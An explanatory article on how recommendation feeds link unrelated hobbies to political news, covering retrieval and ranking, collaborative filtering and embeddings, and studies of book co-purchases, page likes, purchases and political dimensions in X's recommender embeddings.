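# How recommendation feeds link unrelated interests to political news

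## How a feed turns past behaviour into a ranking

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond to them. X, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook use such systems to fill their main feeds, and many news apps use them too. The systems predict engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, replying or sharing, whatever the user's motive. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) write in *Bridging Systems* that social media platforms commonly select the items most likely to produce behaviour the platform can measure.

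Suppose someone uses a video app only for woodworking and has never searched for a politician or liked a campaign clip. One evening, the feed shows them a post about an election. Platforms insert some items by rule, such as advertisements and voting information, but an ordinary post usually appears because a calculation based on past behaviour gave it a high enough score. Political spillover occurs when behaviour toward non-political items leads a system to recommend political ones. The term also covers a slant on one political topic carrying over to another. Whether spillover happens and whether the viewer can stop it are separate questions, and answering them does not settle whether the feed narrows what the viewer sees or changes what they think.

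### Retrieving candidates, then ranking them

A large platform holds too many posts to score every one for every visitor. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, gives the example of a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them. That person leaves records on more than half a million videos. Across all users, the total may be roughly a quadrillion records. A naive program that computed the fit between each user and each post would run millions of times slower than an optimised one.

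Feeds work in two stages. The first, called candidate generation or retrieval, narrows the available posts to a few hundred or a few thousand. The second, ranking, applies a slower and more accurate model to those that remain. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the code X published in 2025 gathers about 1,700 candidates each time a user opens the For You feed, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user does not.

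*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that retrieval favours recall over precision, letting in some irrelevant posts to avoid missing relevant ones. Formally, the system retrieves every item whose similarity to the user exceeds a threshold. In practice, an approximate search finds similar items without checking the whole catalogue. Meta's *SilverTorch Index as Model* (2026) compares this to a librarian who has organised the books well and need not walk every shelf.

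The ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, usually as separate probabilities for actions such as liking and replying, which the system combines into one score. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, who compared the feeds of five platforms for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat the final assembly of the feed as a separate stage, in which the platform spreads out posts by the same creator, mixes topics and adds advertising.

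So to reach the woodworker's feed, the election post had to lie close enough to the woodworker for retrieval to select it, then beat the other retrieved posts on predicted engagement. The ranking model can only choose among the posts that retrieval selects, even when some of them are odd matches for the user.

### Similar content and similar people

Recommender systems define closeness in two ways. Content-based recommendation offers items whose words, images or sound resemble those of items the user engaged with. Collaborative filtering ignores the content and offers items that people with similar behaviour engaged with. Amazon's early "customers who bought this also bought that" feature is a familiar example of collaborative filtering.

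Most platforms rank posts using both the post's content and people's past behaviour. Narayanan points out that content matters most when a post is new and has no audience, and that behaviour becomes more important than content as people respond to the post. Behaviour is also the more important signal about users. Age and location help when someone has just signed up, but they quickly become less useful once the platform has a record of what that person views.

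A collaborative system can take the woodworker from dovetail joints to election posts in a single step if enough people who watch dovetail videos also engage with those posts, whereas a purely content-based system would need many steps. The collaborative system does not need a label marking the posts as political. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) stresses that collaborative filtering uses only engagement data and takes no attributes of users or items as input.

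One standard way to do it is matrix factorisation. Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where each cell records how often that user engaged with that item. Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody has come across more than a sliver of what is on offer. The method looks for two much smaller tables whose product approximates the big one:

R ≈ P · Qᵀ

Here R is the table of past engagement, P holds a short list of numbers for each user, and Q holds a list of the same length for each item. Training adjusts the numbers in P and Q until their products come close to the recorded engagement. The products for items a user has not yet engaged with then serve as predictions.

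Each of those lists is an embedding, which places a user or item in a space where closeness represents predicted affinity. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers mean. Narayanan illustrates this with invented videos that are funny, informative or both. From users' reactions alone, factorisation can recover two attributes that correspond to "funny" and "informative", though it cannot name them. The same process can recover traits that the company never asked about. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the thumbnails they saw seemed to depend on their race, and the company replied that it does not ask for race. Narayanan argues that both could be true, since viewing habits reflect race to some degree and a system that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something like it.

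Narayanan calls plain matrix factorisation a nonstarter for social networks, because Netflix had about 18,000 videos when the technique became famous, whereas social platforms have billions of posts and new ones arrive constantly. But the underlying geometry is still in use. In the code that X (2026) released in May, one part of a neural network turns a user's features and engagement history into an embedding, and another part does the same for posts. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot product (another name for the inner product) with the user's.

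### The woodworker in numbers

The inner product of two lists is the first number of one times the first number of the other, plus the second times the second, and so on. The figures that follow are invented, and each list has two numbers where a real one would have hundreds.

Let the woodworker's vector be (0.8, 0.5). The first number stands for craft content, and the second for a community whose members share craft posts and political posts.

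| Item | Its vector | Inner product with (0.8, 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking video | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Election post | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Jazz clip | (0.3, 0.0) | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0 | 0.24 |

The woodworking video ranks first. The election post ranks second, well ahead of the jazz clip, although this person has never engaged with political content. This person's 0.5 comes entirely from watching the videos that this community watches. Without the second number, the scores would be 0.72 for the woodworking video, 0.08 for the election post and 0.24 for the jazz clip, so jazz would rank above the election.

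The arithmetic may also help explain why a user could struggle to break the link. With everything else fixed, the woodworker's second number would have to drop from 0.5 to below about 0.18 before the jazz clip overtook the election post. Pressing "not interested" might lower that number, but every further woodworking video might raise it again.

The dimensions of a real embedding have no labels, so "craft" and "community" are used here only to make the example easier to follow. The inner product describes retrieval fairly well but ranking less well, because X's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It takes the user's recent engagement history as input, and its computation cannot be reduced to one multiplication per dimension.

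The community number in the example has a real counterpart. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code includes jobs that sort some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, and that both retrieval and ranking use similarity scores based on these communities. The published code does not show what the members of any community have in common. The example also depends on how closely hobbies and politics go together, which can be measured from book purchases and page likes.

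### Four explanations for one election post

Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms, and at a little over 5% on TikTok. Because users don't engage with most recommended posts, a single election post among posts about chisels is weak evidence and may be just another poor recommendation. A steady supply of election posts needs an explanation, but correlated tastes are only one possible explanation.

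If correlated tastes are the cause, the political posts a feed shows should depend on the user's hobby. Woodworkers and yoga enthusiasts should receive different political posts, and those posts should lean left or right to match the views of people who share the hobby. The effect should also persist or grow as the account's history gets longer.

Shared political language links a hobby to political news through the content of posts instead. A woodworker might watch a video complaining about the price of imported timber that uses words like "tariff" and "imports", which also appear in a campaign post on trade. A content-based system can connect the two without data on any other viewer, even if the post went up a minute ago. The connection depends on the political language rather than the hobby, so a woodworker who watched only joinery videos would not be shown trade posts this way.

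The post may also have nothing to do with woodworking. An account with too little history for personal predictions, a situation known as a cold start, gets a feed filled with popular items. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe a related popularity bias that persists after the start, in which items with broad appeal collect more views and likes, making the system more likely to recommend them. Shortly before an election, some of the most popular items will be political. Feeds also deliberately show people unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it, and TikTok does so even for long-standing users. If this explanation is right, new accounts should get much the same political posts whatever their hobby, and those posts should become less common as an account views more woodworking. Correlated tastes predict the opposite, so watching an account over time can help distinguish the two explanations.

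The remaining possible explanation is anger. Furious replies count as engagement just as delighted ones do, so a post that provokes many replies can rank well among people who wish they had never seen it. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that people left unchecked will "engage disproportionately with more sensationalist and provocative content". Ovadya and Thorburn write of a "bias toward division" in systems that reward attention. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides some direct evidence from Twitter (now X). It reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. These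 findings are good evidence on why a hostile political post outranks a mild one, but weaker evidence on why a person with no political history receives either.

The explanations can also combine. A heated post might enter the woodworker's candidate set because fellow woodworkers shared it, then rank higher because heated posts draw replies. Separating the causes still matters because they have different remedies. Waiting may fix a cold start, and changing what counts as engagement would reduce the advantage of angry posts, but neither would do much about the 0.5 in the woodworker's vector.

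### Filter bubble or selective exposure

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees caused by personalisation, while selective exposure is a narrowing caused by the person's own choices. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) draws a similar distinction between pre-selected personalisation, where algorithms tailor content without any deliberate choice by the user, and self-selected personalisation, where people choose for themselves. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) mixes the two terms, attributing the filter bubble to algorithmic filtering and then, a few sentences later, calling the result selective exposure.

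Retrieval and ranking are easy to confuse because either can produce the same feed. Suppose that after a year, the political posts in the woodworker's feed all lean one way. Retrieval may have offered posts from only that side, or it may have offered both and the ranking model adjusted because the woodworker kept scrolling past one of them. A record of what the woodworker watched would look the same in both cases. Even a record of everything on the screen would not fully show which happened, since what the feed shows today depends partly on what the woodworker skipped last month.

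Separating the effects of algorithmic curation from those of users' own selection requires data on several steps at once. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a working mobile news app, links readers' stated preferences, the articles the app showed them and the articles they clicked, so that a gap at one step is not mistaken for a gap at another. Both curation and selection seem to have contributed to ideological sameness on Facebook, according to research by Bakshy and colleagues cited in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026).

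Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded in 2016 that little empirical evidence justified worry about filter bubbles. A decade later, *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* asserts that the idea has held up well, based partly on work showing that collaborative filtering reduces the diversity of content over time. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a feed can lose variety, for example by showing more woodworking and less jazz, without becoming politically one-sided.

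When election posts spill over into a woodworking feed, the feed covers more topics. But if those posts all lean the same way, the person may still see a narrow range of political views. Anyone who claims that a feed narrows or widens what people see therefore needs to specify what they are counting.

### Finding out from the outside

X has published much of its feed's code, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system depends on something missing from the 2025 release, including the ranking models and the production values of the ranking weights. Such code shows which mechanisms exist but often not how strongly they act. Nearly all researchers study a feed's output rather than its code. A 2025 review that Bekavac and Mayer cite covered 176 studies auditing algorithms, and only one of those had inspected source code.

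A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that researchers run to imitate a user with chosen interests. They might set up one account that watches only woodworking and another that watches only jazz, keep everything else the same, and compare the political posts that each receives. A consistent difference between the feeds suggests that the difference in behaviour caused it. Researchers can therefore use test accounts to show that a link exists and to test whether pressing a button breaks it. Test accounts cannot show how common the experience is among real people, who have several interests and whose moods change between sessions. They also cannot show whether a feed changes people's opinions. A new account begins in a cold start, with no past behaviour for the feed to use, so researchers running a short test may mistake posts that are shown because they are popular for spillover from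 the chosen interest.

In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. Such records can be hard to get any other way. Faverjon and colleagues could use Twitter's data service to collect what users had shared, but not which posts Twitter had recommended to whom. With donated records, researchers can measure how often real woodworkers see politics in their feeds, and whether those who pressed "not interested" saw less of it afterwards. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and it is hard to tell which of a donor's past activities led to a recommendation. If a donor's feed contains election posts, the cause might be the woodworking, or a political video from last spring that the donor has forgotten.

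The strongest evidence of how feeds affect what people think comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, for example a ranked one and a chronological one (posts from followed accounts, newest first), and compare the groups afterwards. Because assignment is random, differences larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the feed. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a large field experiment that compared algorithmic curation with sharing between peers, found that the algorithm exposed people to less novel content but got them to engage with more of it. The algorithm therefore appears to create a filter bubble if researchers measure exposure, but to do the opposite if they measure engagement.

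An experiment of this kind usually compares one whole feed with another, so it may show that ranking matters without showing which of the four explanations is responsible. It also changes the feed for only a limited group. If a platform switched everyone at once, the people who make the posts would adapt to the new rules too. Narayanan thinks this kind of mutual adjustment between design, users and creators causes many of the effects that people blame on the algorithm alone.

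## Book purchases and page likes that predict politics

The 0.5 that linked the woodworker to a community of political posters was invented. A real recommender can learn a similar link only if people who share a hobby respond to politics a little differently from everyone else, and if that difference shows in the purchases, likes and clicks it learns from. People with a particular hobby can engage more with politics of every kind, or they can lean toward one side. These two patterns are easy to confuse, and some of the best-known findings cover only which side people lean toward.

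### Zoology on the left, climatology on the right

In *Millions of online book co-purchases reveal partisan differences* (2017), Shi, Shi and colleagues used Amazon's lists of what else each book's customers had bought to find out which science books people buy along with liberal and conservative books. In spring 2013 they began with one book by Barack Obama and one by Mitt Romney, looked up every title on each book's list (up to 100), and repeated this until no new titles appeared. The resulting network had 1.3 million books and about 26.5 million links. Coders classified 673 of the political titles as conservative and 583 as liberal.

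Shi and colleagues then estimated each scientific field's political alignment as the share of its links to political books that involved conservative ones. A score of 0.5 means an even split. Zoology scored 0.21, astronomy 0.26 and physics 0.37, while medicine scored 0.56 and climatology 0.73. Applied fields tended to have more conservative scores.

In most of the fields that attracted both sides equally, liberals and conservatives bought different books. In climatology, the titles linked to conservative books were at the edge of the network because customers bought them with one another but seldom with other books in the field. A recommender works with individual titles rather than library categories, so it can use differences that the field averages hide.

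But alignment counts only the links to political books, which made up under 2% of the links to each broad branch of science. Sport and the performing arts also had little connection with politics. Someone who buys a zoology book will mostly see nonpolitical books. The 0.21 means that if a political book does appear, it will probably be liberal.

The recommendation lists may also have created some of the pattern. When customers buy a book because a list shows it, they strengthen the link that put it there. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the analysis at Barnes & Noble, where only 9% of Amazon's links appeared. The two shops' alignment scores still correlated at 0.76, so a quirk of Amazon's algorithm probably doesn't explain the pattern. But both shops recommended books by co-purchase and could have magnified a small difference in taste.

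Books are also an unusually political product. *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization* (Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra, 2022) extended the approach to the rest of Amazon's catalogue and found cultural products four times as polarised as any other segment. The first classifier was trained only on liberal and conservative examples, so it labelled every product one or the other, 51.8% of them conservative. The final version, which was also trained on non-political examples, classed 88.6% of unlabelled products as non-political.

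### Weak signals in large numbers

Facebook likes cover more of life than books do. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected likes from 58,466 American volunteers, an average of about 170 each. They built a table of users and likes and used a close relative of matrix factorisation to compress it to 100 numbers per user, without any information about anyone's politics. A simple regression on those numbers distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85.

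An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85 means that if the model scores one random Democrat and one random Republican, it ranks them correctly 85% of the time. It classifies a single person correctly less often, about 77% of the time if the scores in each group follow ordinary bell curves. That is far better than a coin toss, but the likes included openly political pages such as Barack Obama's, so these figures overstate how well hobbies alone predict party.

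Purchases predict politics at least as well. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used donations to political committees, charities and other non-profits to label more than 30 million payment cards by their owners' likely side on social issues. They then trained a model to predict that side, mainly from which of 1,000 merchants each cardholder had ever paid. On cards it had not seen, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 and was right 82% of the time, averaged over the two sides. Transactions alone gave nearly 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for home-county demographics. However, the most useful merchants included media subscriptions and other non-profits, and people who donate to causes probably have firmer views than people who don't.

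*What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this. The study linked the page likes of 1,230 American survey respondents to the political views they reported in 2016, and analysed the 5,155 pages that at least 30 respondents liked. It gave each page a homogeneity score, which is 0 if the page's fans have the same political mix as everyone else and rises the more their mix differs.

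| Type of page | Average homogeneity |
|---|---|
| Political | 0.22 |
| Partisan news | 0.18 |
| Music | 0.06 |
| Sports | 0.05 |
| Food and drink | 0.04 |
| Cars and transportation | 0.04 |

Exceptions included the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A, which scored 0.17 after a dispute over its owner's opposition to same-sex marriage, and NASCAR, which scored 0.11. The Boston Red Sox scored 0.00. Praet and colleagues conclude that lifestyle pages still bring together people who disagree about politics. Among both liberals and conservatives, 97% had at least a modest share of lifestyle likes that leaned toward the other side.

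Likes can predict party well even though most of them barely lean, because many weak signals add up. In an invented example, 5.5% of conservatives and 4.5% of liberals like a page. Knowing that someone likes it multiplies the odds that they are conservative by 5.5/4.5, or about 1.22, which is almost useless on its own. Liking ten such pages that all lean conservative multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which turns an even chance into 88%. Real likes add up more slowly because they overlap and point in different directions.

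The invented page would score about 0.02 for homogeneity. In a sample of about a thousand people, a page with no political lean scores around 0.04 by chance alone, which is also the average for food and cars. So Praet and colleagues could rule out a large lean in those categories but not a small one. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect much smaller leans.

People's online posts can also reveal their politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models from 2024 on posts by Americans whose party the researchers knew or could infer. The models had to say which party each writer was closer to. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.685 for Debate.org users and 0.799 for Reddit users, based on posts outside the politics category. Accuracy stayed high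 when the researchers removed posts with explicit political content. Posts about religion were almost as revealing as posts about politics, while those about sport, music and fashion were less so. The models were more confident about posts that contained words such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift".

Lee and colleagues also found that posts in a category revealed more about users' politics when the category's language resembled political language, and when more of its users took part in political discussion. A hobby can therefore be linked to politics through shared language as well as shared users. However, the people studied were politically expressive. The Debate.org users had all stated a party, and the Reddit users came from two partisan forums, although the researchers excluded what they wrote there.

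### How a hobby acquires a lean

*Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) explains how a taste could come to predict ideology without a deep connection between the two. People tend to form ties with others who resemble them and pick up habits from those they know. If liberals are very slightly more likely to enjoy lattes, a liberal will know slightly more latte drinkers and be slightly more likely to become one. Drinking lattes then becomes a better sign of who is liberal, and so of who will get on with whom, which sorts later friendships a little further. In the paper's computer simulations, this loop turned very small affinities into large cultural divides.

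*Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (Ruch, Zhang and Macy, 2022) describes a later experiment by Macy and colleagues that tested the influence half of the loop. Liberals and conservatives gave their opinions on the same issues on ten separate websites. On eight of them, participants could see how earlier visitors had answered. The same issue became a liberal cause on some of these sites and a conservative one on others, depending largely on who had answered first. The experiment concerned opinions rather than hobbies, but it shows that which political side something ends up on can be almost accidental.

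DellaPosta, Shi and Macy argue that demographic differences alone cannot account for most of the political differences in lifestyle. Ruch, Zhang and Macy examined thousands of Facebook interests and found that the most politically extreme ones depended heavily on demographics. For example, Black artists and performers ranked among the most liberal interests, mainly because Black Americans lean Democratic. Adjusting for race, age, education, gender and income moved interests about 27% closer to the political centre. Most of the lean remained, which is consistent with DellaPosta, Shi and Macy's argument.

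Some tastes have a real affinity with political views. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (2018) reports on a follow-up study which found that liberals do prefer lattes, and that income, gender and local availability do not explain the preference. Attitudes to globalisation explained it best, since conservatives tended to avoid products that sound foreign.

A company can also quickly give its customer base a political lean by taking a stance on a divisive issue. Conway and Boxell studied 116 such stances. In the month after a widely known one, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company and donors who opposed it spent 12% less. The gap then shrank but was still there a year later. A collaborative filtering system could detect such a lean from purchases alone.

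If the feedback loop between taste and politics is still running, the tastes of liberals and conservatives should be drifting further apart. Bertrand and Kamenica (*Coming apart?*, 2020) measured cultural distance by how well an algorithm could predict a person's group from, for example, the films they watched or the brands they bought. Liberals and conservatives grew further apart in their social attitudes, but the distance between them in media and shopping stayed broadly constant from the 1990s into the 2010s. Perhaps the loop had already had its full effect by the 1990s, or perhaps new products and shows keep resetting it. These results give little support to the popular idea that more and more of daily life is turning partisan.

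### Six extra clicks per thousand

Even a very weak correlation can change how a recommender orders posts. Suppose the recommender ranks posts by predicted click rate and has room in the feed for only one of two posts. The click rates in this example are invented.

| Post | Click rate, viewers of the hobby | Click rate, all users |
|---|---|---|
| Election post | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Rival post | 2.4% | 2.4% |

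Because the feed has only one place to fill, a difference of 0.6 percentage points in click rates is enough for it to show the election post to everyone who follows the hobby and to no one else. Of every 1,000 people who follow the hobby, 26 would click on the post, compared with 20 of every 1,000 users in general. If one user in twenty follows the hobby, the correlation between following it and clicking on the post is about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

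The result depends on how close the two posts' rates are. If the rival post's rate were 2.7%, nobody would see the election post, and the same correlation would have no effect. Woodworking videos would probably rank above both posts in a woodworker's feed, so the correlation matters mainly for the places those videos don't fill.

The system also has to detect the difference. If it estimated each rate separately, it would need to show each post to the hobby's viewers about 50,000 times before 2.6% stood out clearly from 2.4%. A large video platform can do that quickly with a popular post, but a small news app may never manage it. Embeddings reduce the data needed, because the system can use evidence about one post to make predictions about similar posts.

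### From the population to a particular feed

None of this shows that a particular platform sends election posts to woodworkers. A platform may limit political posts by rule, or its retrieval stage may never select them for people who watch woodworking videos. Kosinski and colleagues, and Conway and Boxell, also trained their models to predict political leaning, whereas a feed predicts engagement. Someone whose purchases clearly mark them as conservative may still scroll past every campaign post, and a feed that learned from this behaviour would stop showing them such posts.

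Many tastes barely predict politics. Following the Red Sox, for example, reveals almost nothing about a person's political views. Praet and colleagues expect their figures to overstate the divide because their respondents were more interested in politics than most Americans, and those most interested in political news also had the most one-sided lifestyle likes. The same caution applies to data on donors and people who buy political books. On the other hand, the analysis included only pages with at least 30 fans among the respondents. This excluded most small craft communities, some of which could easily have a distinctive political mix that the study missed.

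Amazon's lists come closest to linking correlation with recommendation, because customers saw the same pattern that Shi and colleagues measured. But unlike a recommendation feed, a list of books doesn't prompt replies or load new items every time someone scrolls.

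## Left and right inside X's recommendations

Shopping baskets and page likes carry political information, but they do not show how a recommender uses it. Two French studies from 2026 looked for left and right political positions in recommenders' embeddings. Faverjon and colleagues trained their own recommender on Twitter data, so they could inspect every number in it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, worked backwards from suggestions X showed to real people. The studies share an author, Pedro Ramaciotti, and a method for estimating people's politics, so an error in that method would affect both.

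### A recommender built from shared links

Faverjon and colleagues began with 361,831 French users who followed enough politicians for the researchers to estimate their politics. They drew about 40,000 of these users at random and kept any of each user's last 3,200 tweets that linked to a page outside Twitter. That left 23.5 million tweets linking to 426,014 domains. These domains served as the recommender's items, so it predicted which other sites a user would share.

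Political position came from separate data. People mostly follow politicians they agree with, so researchers can place users and members of parliament on a common map by fitting a model of who follows whom:

P(user i follows politician j) = logistic(aᵢ + bⱼ − γdᵢⱼ²)

Here aᵢ reflects how many accounts the user follows, bⱼ how popular the politician is, and dᵢⱼ how far apart the two are on the map. γ is a scaling constant, and the logistic function turns the result into a probability. Fitting the model places users close to the politicians they follow. The researchers derived a left-right scale from the map by matching the parties on it to their positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, where political scientists rate parties from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). A second scale measures hostility to elites and institutions, which in France is common at both ends of the left-right scale. *Mapping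 the political landscape from data traces* (2026) applies the same approach to February 2023 data on who follows whom, and also places 400 French websites using the links that people shared.

The recommender used none of these positions. It factorised a table of how often each user had shared each domain (R ≈ P · Qᵀ, as before), with no negative numbers allowed in P or Q. Each user and each domain received 12 numbers, because 12 gave the best predictions. With fewer, the model missed real patterns, and with more it began to fit random noise in the data.

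The researchers tested the predictions by holding back some of the sharing records and having the model name ten sites for each user. On average, users had shared 35% of the sites named for them, a Hits@10 of 0.35. Random guesses would have been right about once in 10,000 tries.

### Two political dimensions out of twelve

*Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, an earlier paper on the same data, had already reported that some of the learned dimensions followed users' politics. Faverjon and colleagues set out to measure how closely. They called the 12 dimensions L0 to L11 and defined an attribution factor that compares each one with a known attribute:

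Sⱼ(φ) = (E[Lⱼ | Φ = φ] − E[Lⱼ]) / σⱼ

The formula subtracts the average value of dimension j among all users from the average among users at political position φ, then divides by the standard deviation σⱼ, which measures how spread out users are along that dimension. Suppose all users average 0.10 on some dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.20, while far-left users average 0.50. The factor for the far left is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 2. If the dimension were unrelated to politics, the factor would be close to 0 at every position.

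The researchers averaged the factor's absolute value over the whole scale to get a single figure for each dimension, including hostility to elites, age and gender.

| User attribute | Highest average factors |
|---|---|
| Left-right position | 0.94 (L4), 0.59 (L3) |
| Hostility to elites | 0.44 (L6), 0.29 (L4) |
| Age | 0.16 |
| Gender | 0.14 |

L4 corresponds to the left and L3 to the right. One passage in the paper reverses the two, but the results for media outlets confirm this reading. The researchers had a separate classification of French outlets, based on which ones link to one another. On L4, left-wing outlets had a factor of 1.77, while the next category, local outlets, had only 0.48. On L3, the highest values were 1.18 for "identitarian" outlets, a far-right category, and 0.81 for right-wing outlets. *How algorithms recommend political content on social networks*, a set of slides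 by Faverjon and Ramaciotti Morales on the same work, also labels L3 as right-leaning and L4 as left-leaning.

The recommender probably needed two dimensions for what people think of as one scale because its numbers can't be negative. If they could, one dimension would be enough, since a left-wing user at −1 and a left-wing site at −1 would multiply to +1, while the same user and a right-wing site at +1 would multiply to −1. Without negative numbers, no dimension can lower a score, so each side needs its own. Someone who shares neither left-wing nor right-wing sites can have values near zero on both dimensions, which then have little effect on that person's recommendations.

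The low figures for age and gender matter because young people and women in this panel were further left than other users, so a dimension that tracked age rather than politics could have looked political. Language and an interest in ecology came closer to the political dimensions, with factors of 0.45 and 0.4. Some overlap with ecology is unsurprising because it is a political cause in France, with its own party, but it does show that an interest people mention in their profiles can overlap with a political dimension. Faverjon and colleagues accept that they could not control for every trait that might influence both politics and sharing, and they do not claim that people's politics cause their positions in the embedding.

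Part of this result was almost inevitable, because everyone in the panel followed politicians and many of the links they shared were presumably to news. A recommender that missed the difference between left-wing and right-wing sites would have predicted their behaviour badly. The more useful finding is that the difference is concentrated in a few dimensions, because researchers can weaken those dimensions and see how that affects the recommendations.

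### Turning the political dimensions down

Faverjon and colleagues multiplied every user's and every site's values on L3 and L4 by 1 − α, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Because a score multiplies the user's value by the site's, the contribution of these dimensions is multiplied by (1 − α)², so halving the values leaves a quarter of the contribution.

The example of a hypothetical far-left user shows how this can change a ranking. The "political part" is the share of the score that comes from L3 and L4.

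| Site | Political part | Other part | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing magazine | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| National newspaper | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The magazine ranks higher at first, but the newspaper overtakes it well before the political part disappears, because people of all political views share the newspaper and its score depends little on L3 or L4.

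Similarly, recommendations for every political group moved toward the centre in the experiment. The smallest drop in accuracy was 0.02, for users on the right, and the largest was 0.11, for those on the far left. Faverjon and colleagues call these losses marginal, but that seems to understate the loss for the far left, since accuracy across all users was only 0.35 to begin with.

Diversity also fell, measured as the spread of left-right positions among the ten sites recommended to a user. Before the change, users received a mix of large mainstream outlets and outlets from their own side. Afterwards, the mainstream outlets remained but most of the partisan ones disappeared. A far-left user would therefore see fewer outlets that matched their own side and a narrower range of views.

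### Working backwards from "Who to follow"

X suggests new accounts in a panel titled "Who to follow", which reportedly produces more than an eighth of all follow links on the platform. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recruited volunteers in France who installed a browser plug-in that recorded the suggestions they saw. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers donated 2,549,008 suggestions. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers and added the volunteers' own accounts, for a total of 26,509.

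They could reconstruct the embedding because Twitter's engineers had published its design. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, describe a system trained on more than 100 billion links, including who follows whom and who engages with which tweets. It scores a possible link as follows:

score = (u + r) · v

Here u is the user's embedding, v is the embedding of the account or tweet at the other end of the link, and r is a vector for the type of link, so the same pair of accounts can score differently for different types. Training raises the scores of real links and lowers those of false ones, which the engineers made by replacing one end of a real link with something picked at random.

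Bouchaud and Ramaciotti worked backwards from X's suggestions to estimate the accounts' positions. They gave each of the 26,509 accounts a random position in a 256-dimensional space, then adjusted the positions until the formula gave high scores to suggestions X had made and low scores to ones it had not. For every real link they generated three false ones. Some of these pointed to friends of friends, which are accounts that a volunteer does not follow but someone they follow does. These were the hardest to reject, since 62.4% of X's real suggestions were also friends of friends. They also trained the model on follow links among the accounts, with 37.4% of the weight, because suggestions and follow links together predicted X's behaviour better than either did alone.

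The reconstruction cannot recover the actual coordinates X uses. Rotating the whole space changes every coordinate but leaves every inner product the same, so the suggestions can reveal at most where accounts lie relative to one another.

Even those relative positions are approximate. The researchers held back some of X's suggestions and had the model distinguish them from friends of friends that X had not suggested, which it did with an AUC of 0.700. Ranking candidates by follower count gave 0.425, worse than chance. In another test, the model ranked held-back suggestions alongside 100 friends of friends that X had not suggested, and its top choice was a real suggestion 72.5% of the time. The model therefore captures much of what X does but also misses a substantial part. It had no data on likes or reposts, and it could not reproduce the rules X uses to filter and reorder suggestions after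 scoring them.

The volunteers who reported their details tended to be left-leaning men over 35. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked how much this mattered by rebuilding the space from parts of the data. After allowing for rotation and similar changes, a rerun on the full data matched about 85% of the variation in the original positions, while a version built only from volunteers over 35 matched 55%. Some of that drop must come from having less data, but the fine detail of the space evidently depends on who volunteered.

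### One direction among 256

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had left-right positions for 8,249 of the accounts. They looked for the direction in the space along which an account's position correlated best with its politics. A direction here is a set of 256 weights, and an account's position along it is the inner product of the account's vector with those weights. They found the weights with canonical correlation analysis, which is equivalent to ordinary linear regression when applied to one attribute at a time.

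The best direction for left-right position reached a correlation of 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 256 adjustable weights, chance alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.18. The researchers repeated the search for other attributes, which they had estimated from profiles, follower counts and posts.

| Attribute | Correlation along its best direction |
|---|---|
| Left-right position | 0.887 |
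| Hostility to elites | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
| Gender | 0.384 |

The left-right positions come from follow links to members of parliament, and the researchers built the space partly from follow links too. Some of the 0.887 may therefore reflect the follow data rather than X's suggestions. A space built from suggestions alone avoids this overlap, but it predicted X's behaviour less well, with an AUC below 0.65.

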